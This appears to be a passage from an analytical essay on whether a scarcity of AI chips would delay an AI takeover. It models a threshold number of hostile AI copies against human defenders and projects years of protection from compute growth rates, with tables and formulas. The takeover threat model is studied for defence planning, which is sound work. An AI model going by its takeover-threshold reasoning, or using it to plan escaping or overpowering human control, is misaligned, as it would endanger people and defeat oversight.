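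We can write a simple version of the relative threshold. Suppose that H people work on defence, helped by D loyal copies, and that every copy on either side does the work of q people. Let r be the ratio of hostile work to defensive work at which a takeover becomes credible. It is below one if surprise favours the attackers, and above one if people can easily cut the power. The number of hostile copies needed is then

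r × (H / q + D)

With 10 million human defenders, r set to one and no loyal copies, the threshold is 10 million hostile copies at human level, or 100,000 if each does the work of 100 people, as in the simple division. If people also assign a million loyal copies to defence, the threshold of 100,000 rises to 1.1 million. As q increases, the human defenders matter less and the threshold approaches the number of loyal copies.

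This changes what scarcity can do. Let hostile AIs command a fraction f of the supply S, and let people use a fraction g for defence. The hostile side reaches the threshold when

S × (f − r × g) > r × H / q

If f is 10%, g is 1% and r is one, reaching the threshold takes a supply of 111 million copies at human level, but only 1.1 million when each copy does the work of 100 people. If people instead use 10% of the supply for defence, the left side is zero and the hostile AIs never reach the threshold, however many chips the world has. A shortage of chips helps only by keeping the copies few enough that the human defenders make a difference, which is harder when the copies are more skilled.

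The calculation assumes that the defenders' copies are loyal, which favours the defence. People who no longer trusted any copy of the hostile model might have to rely on an older model. If each copy of the older model does the work of only ten people, a million of them would raise the threshold by 100,000 hostile copies, rather than the million added by the same number of loyal copies of the newer model.

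## How the years of protection depend on the threshold

Any protection from scarce compute is temporary, because factories keep making chips and engineers keep finding ways to run more copies on each one. How long the protection lasts depends on the threshold population, how many human-equivalents hostile AIs could command today, and how fast that number grows.

### From a threshold to years

Write S₀ for today's supply of human-equivalents and g for the factor by which it grows each year. After t years the supply is S₀ × g^t, and hostile AIs that command a fraction f of it have f × S₀ × g^t human-equivalents. Protection ends when this reaches N\*. Solving for the time gives the years of protection:

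T = ln(N\* / (f × S₀)) / ln g

A negative answer means that the commanded supply has already passed the threshold.

Suppose hostile AIs command a million human-equivalents today and the supply grows 2.5-fold a year. A threshold of 10 million then gives 2.5 years of protection, 100 million gives 5 years, and a billion gives 7.5. Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds the same amount of time:

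1 / log10(g) years

A tenfold error in f or S₀ changes the answer just as much. An error in g stretches or shrinks the whole period.

Guesses at the threshold in forum discussions range from 5,000 human-equivalents to 10 billion, a factor of 2 million. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the highest threshold would be reached about 16 years after the lowest.

### How fast the supply grows

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that could serve as g. According to its *Data Insights*, the AI chips sold in each quarter have about 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier, so new capacity doubles roughly every nine months. That rate dates from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth was about sixfold a year in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

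Copies run on all the chips in use, including older ones. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, and from then on chips less than a year old provide 60% of its computing power. The stock can grow faster for a while after a surge in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, when new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

The capacity for running agents, which depends on memory as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. But this is only one year's growth, during a switch to a new generation of Nvidia chips, so it's weak evidence of a lasting rate. Epoch AI found slower growth in its May 2026 calculation with the model Kimi K2.6, with arithmetic capacity rising 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth (the speed at which chips read their memory) rising 4.1-fold. Because the slower-growing of the two limits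 output in the long run, Epoch AI expected the number of tokens the world's chips can produce to grow 3.4-fold a year.

These figures all describe hardware, but developers also find ways to do the same work with less computation, which lowers prices. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

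| What grows | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| Token output with a fixed model | 3.4 times | 1.9 |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6 times | 1.5 |
| Performance per dollar of AI work | 13 times | 0.9 |

### What the fall in cost measures

Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks: mathematics problems at competition and research level, science questions, chess puzzles and puzzles from an unfamiliar game. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they counted both the number of tokens the model used and the price of each token. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Emberson and Roodman's result is more useful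 here because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run if it needs far more of them.

One of the fastest drops in cost was on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. OpenAI's o3 scored 75%, on a scale where pure guessing scores zero, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is a fall of at least 80-fold a year, much faster than the average across the five benchmarks. Costs fell by 39 to 43% a quarter on the game puzzles, or about 7-fold to 9-fold a year, and by 50 to 52% a quarter on the mathematics problems, or about 16-fold to 19-fold a year.

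The rate also depends on how new the capability is. On average, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it and by 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. The early rate would matter most for the scarcity argument, because the first human-level AIs will also be new. If that rate reflected real savings in computation, the number of human-equivalents the same chips could run would grow tenfold in about six months.

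But part of the early fall in price may be unrelated to computation. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without having tested it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* concludes that the cost of producing the work may therefore be falling more slowly than its price. When a company cuts its profit margin, customers can afford more copies, but the world's chips can't run any more of them.

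Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, in which case the cheap model matches the expensive one on the test but does worse at other work. The data cover only three years. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* says that the figures for years before 2023 extend the later trend backwards and draw on outside research. Emberson and Roodman warn against reading the numbers as exact, but consider it indisputable that the price has fallen very fast.

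### Why the rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying all three main rates to account for more chips, better chips and cheaper AI counts the same improvements more than once. The product of 2.5, 4.6 and 13 is about 150, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take five and a half months.

The supply is the computing capacity of the chips divided by the computation each human-equivalent needs. Call these K and c, so that

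S = K / c

K grows when companies spend more on chips and when each dollar buys more computing power. The price of a piece of AI work is roughly

price = c / (computing power per dollar) × the seller's markup

An increase in computing power per dollar therefore both raises K and lowers the price. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Multiplying 2.5 by 13 gives 32.5, but this counts the gain twice. Dividing by 1.49 to count it only once gives about 22.

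Even 22 is right only if markups stayed the same and the benchmarks represent useful work. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 estimate *Price of Progress* appears in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked only at open models, where competition should keep markups low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute a gain of around 3-fold a year to more efficient algorithms. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in chips, that gives

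2.5 × 3 = 7.5

The supply of human-equivalents with a fixed set of skills may therefore grow 7.5-fold to 22-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about nine to 14 months. A 13-fold rate falls within this range only by coincidence, because the 13-fold fall in cost does not include the growth in spending on chips.

The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents already includes the growth in the number of chips, so multiplying it by 2.5 would count every new chip twice. Multiplying it by the 3-fold gain from algorithms is more defensible and gives about 14. Gundlach and colleagues divided out hardware prices to get that 3. If those prices reflect arithmetic alone, the 3 may still include some of the gain from better memory, which the product would then count twice.

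### Starting from 7 million

Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's inference chips could run 7 million digital workers in October 2025. The table uses this figure as the starting supply and shows how many years after that date hostile AIs would command enough human-equivalents, first if they command the whole supply and then if they command 1% of it.

| Threshold, N\* | Commanded share, f | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 4.6 times | 13 times |
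|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | already passed | already passed | already passed |
| 10 million | 100% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 100% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 1% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 1% | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 million | 1% | 7.9 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 10.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

If a takeover needed 100 million human-equivalents and the AIs controlled everything, the supply would be large enough in September 2028 at the slowest rate, in mid-2027 at the middle rate, and in October 2026 at the fastest.

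Lowering f from 100% to 1% has the same effect as raising the threshold a hundredfold, and adds 5, 3 or 1.8 years of protection. These years are less secure than those gained from a shortage of chips, because the commanded share could rise a hundredfold in a day. A government that relied on f staying at 1% would depend more on its monitoring and off switches than on the chip shortage.

The uncertainty in the starting supply matters as much. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval, from 400,000 to about 300 million workers, the date when the supply reaches the threshold varies by 7.2 years at the slowest growth rate, 4.3 at the middle rate and 2.6 at the fastest. With a threshold of 100 million, f at 100% and growth of 2.5 times a year, the low end of the interval gives six years of protection. At the high end, the supply was already three times the threshold in 2025.

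The years of protection also depend on whose chips we count. In January 2026 the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents, which could run about 210 million human-equivalents at Epoch AI's median of 0.07 chips each. Starting from that number, about 30 times the 7 million, takes 3.7 years off every figure in the slowest-growth column. AIs that controlled all the world's chips would already have passed a threshold of 100 million and would pass a billion within two years.

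The world's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is too low if we count only OpenAI's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew around 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow from 7 million to 100 million human-equivalents in 1.9 years instead of 2.9. But OpenAI can't outgrow the world indefinitely. It had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and if that share kept growing 1.6-fold a year (4 / 2.5), it would reach 100% in about five years.

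### Starting from 20,000

Seven million may be far too high a starting point, because the first AIs as good as the best human experts may use much more computation than GPT-5 did. Ryan Greenblatt examines this possibility in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a forum post written when OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute.

He starts with that spending, about $570,000 an hour, and assumes that it triples every year for three years, to about $15 million an hour. A top expert costs perhaps $300 an hour. If the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, each hour of its work costs $3,000, and the budget pays for 5,000 running at once. Each works about four times as many hours as a person, so

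15,000,000 / 3,000 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

Earlier estimates for the same moment, including those by Karnofsky and Davidson, were in the tens or hundreds of millions. Greenblatt's is lower mainly because he allows the AI to cost more than the person it matches. His spending forecast has been roughly accurate so far. It implies about $4 million an hour for the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was spending about $4.5 million an hour. Under his other assumptions, Anthropic's spending was enough for 6,000 human-equivalents.

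Twenty thousand is well below most proposed thresholds, so Greenblatt's first step supports the scarcity argument, but his next step limits how long scarcity would help. He notes that GPT-4o mini came about a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and was perhaps as capable overall, a gain of around 20-fold a year. He admits that he chose a striking example, but he expects AIs to be speeding up AI research by the time this matters, and the most expensive uses of inference compute to have the most waste to remove. He writes that even at 50-fold a year, it would take a year to reach millions of human-equivalents. At that rate, 20,000 would become only one million after a year, and 10 million after about 19 months.

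| Threshold | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 13 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.3 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 10 million | 6.8 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 million | 9.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

A reader asked how long the scarcity would last, arguing that three months of it would hardly change the strategic outcome. Greenblatt replied that three months or less seemed plausible. Getting from 20,000 to a million in that time would take a 50-fold gain, so he presumably had in mind AI research already running much faster than today's. He thought even a short delay would make a difference, because by the time costs had dropped, the same money might buy substantially superhuman AIs instead of ones that only match top experts.

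A low starting number of copies is also less reassuring if developers can trade the number of tasks an AI completes for the difficulty of those tasks, because a small supply of expert-level copies may later exist alongside an even smaller supply of better ones. Greenblatt also points out that operators might run few expert-level copies at first, because cheaper, weaker ones would get more done on most tasks.

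### Limits on the growth of chips

The formula assumes that g stays constant, which for a threshold of a billion means for years. AI chips require three main inputs: processor dies, high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced dies. If dies had been the only limit, these companies could have made about eight times as many chips by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices. But they had already bought nearly all the memory and packaging, so most further growth has to come from new factories.

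TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, using the midpoint of each estimate. Capacity therefore grew 2.6-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second. Computing power can grow faster than packaging capacity if each chip gets better. But a shortage of memory would limit the number of agents even if factories could make more processors.

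Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI sets out how the delay grows with the amount a company spends on compute:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
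| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors also want to see returns from one round of spending before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay later rounds. If compute spending kept growing at OpenAI's mid-2025 rate of 2.2-fold a year, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Adding about a year of delay for every tenfold increase in scale moves this to about 2035. Growing from OpenAI's $15 billion to a trillion dollars in ten years means average growth of about 1.5-fold a year in dollars, or 2.3-fold in computing power if chips keep improving at 49% a year. Without the delays, computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year. The delays therefore lengthen the time needed for a tenfold increase in computing power from 1.9 years to 2.8.

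Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be only half as large. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the more typical one to two years, and a determined government could shorten other projects. Measured growth in new capacity, at 2.5-fold a year, is already close to what the slower forecast implies. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

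Electricity could become a tighter limit. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year while its data centres' power capacity tripled, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If the same holds worldwide, a hundredfold increase in computing power over five years would need about 24 times as much electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI already draws tens of gigawatts. Starting from 20 gigawatts, AI would then draw about 480, roughly equal to total US use today. Thresholds that need a further hundredfold increase from chips alone would therefore probably take longer to reach than the tables suggest.

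Money is another constraint. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter of that year, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find other investors to keep expanding at the same rate.

If annual chip sales stayed at the level of the last twelve months, the stock of chips would still grow by 60% in the first year and 38% in the second. With chips that last seven years, it would level off at about four times its present size. A threshold ten times the number of copies hostile AIs could command today would be out of reach until developers found ways to run more copies per chip. At the estimated 3-fold annual gain from algorithms, they would gain the remaining factor of 2.4 in less than a year. Limits on chips therefore lengthen the protection much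 more if progress in algorithms also slows.

### More computation for harder tasks

The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, and a takeover might need skills more advanced than any that developers have yet made efficient. Epoch AI describes how training models to do harder tasks often works by letting them reason for longer and take more steps, so each new skill tends to need a lot of computation per task at first. If the first AI capable of a takeover needs a hundred times as much computation per task as the starting estimate assumes, this adds 5 years of protection at 2.5-fold growth, or 1.8 years at 13-fold.

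The larger figure probably overstates the delay, since developers will work on making that AI more efficient as soon as they have it. But falling costs might help hostile AIs less if they have to outwit defenders who use the newest models. The hostile AIs would then have to keep up with those models, so the cost of a fixed level of performance would be the wrong guide to how fast their numbers could grow. Their numbers might grow at a rate closer to that of hardware, or more slowly if each new generation of models needs more computation than the last.

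Demand also affects how much computing power hostile AIs could obtain. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens people and companies use has been growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed model has been growing 3.4-fold. It expects a shortage to push up the price of the most capable models while ordinary users move to cheaper ones. AIs that had to rent chips could then afford a smaller share of the supply each year, even as the total grew, but AIs that misused their developer's chips would not have to pay that price.

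### A threshold that moves

The formula also assumes that N\* stays where it is. If it falls by a factor s each year, because copies become more skilled or people hand over more control to AI, the two changes combine:

T = ln(N\* / (f × S₀)) / ln(g × s)

If the supply grows 2.5-fold a year and the threshold halves each year, the ratio of threshold to supply shrinks 5-fold a year. A supply that starts at 7 million then reaches a threshold that starts at 100 million in 1.7 years, instead of the 2.9 years it would take if the threshold stayed fixed.

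The threshold could also rise as people use more AI for defence. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the same gap would take 5.2 years to close. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the supply, the hostile AIs would never reach it.

### When the clock starts

The protection from scarcity begins to matter only when some AI has the skills a takeover requires, and factories keep making chips until then.

Slow progress in AI skill therefore weakens the scarcity argument, although it may improve safety in other ways. Suppose the first capable AI needs 80 H100-equivalents per human-equivalent whenever it arrives, a takeover needs 10 million human-equivalents, and hostile AIs control all the world's chips. Suppose also that the world's stock of chips is 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026 and grows 2.5-fold a year. Once the AI exists, better algorithms also let each chip run more copies, so the supply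 of human-equivalents grows 7.5-fold a year.

| The AI arrives at the end of | Human-equivalents on arrival | Protection after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 430,000 | 19 months |
| 2028 | 2.7 million | 8 months |
| 2029 | 6.8 million | 2 months |
| 2030 | 17 million | None |

With a commanded share of 10%, each of the first three rows would gain 14 months, and the last would show about 11 months of protection. An AI that arrived later might also need fewer than 80 chips, because researchers would have had more time to improve their methods. That would shorten the protection further.

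The date when capable AI arrives also depends on the supply of chips. Denain and colleagues point out that millions of digital workers who learned on the job and shared what they learned could pick up missing skills very quickly. The chips that now run millions of less capable copies could therefore help capable AI arrive sooner, when fewer chips would exist to run it.
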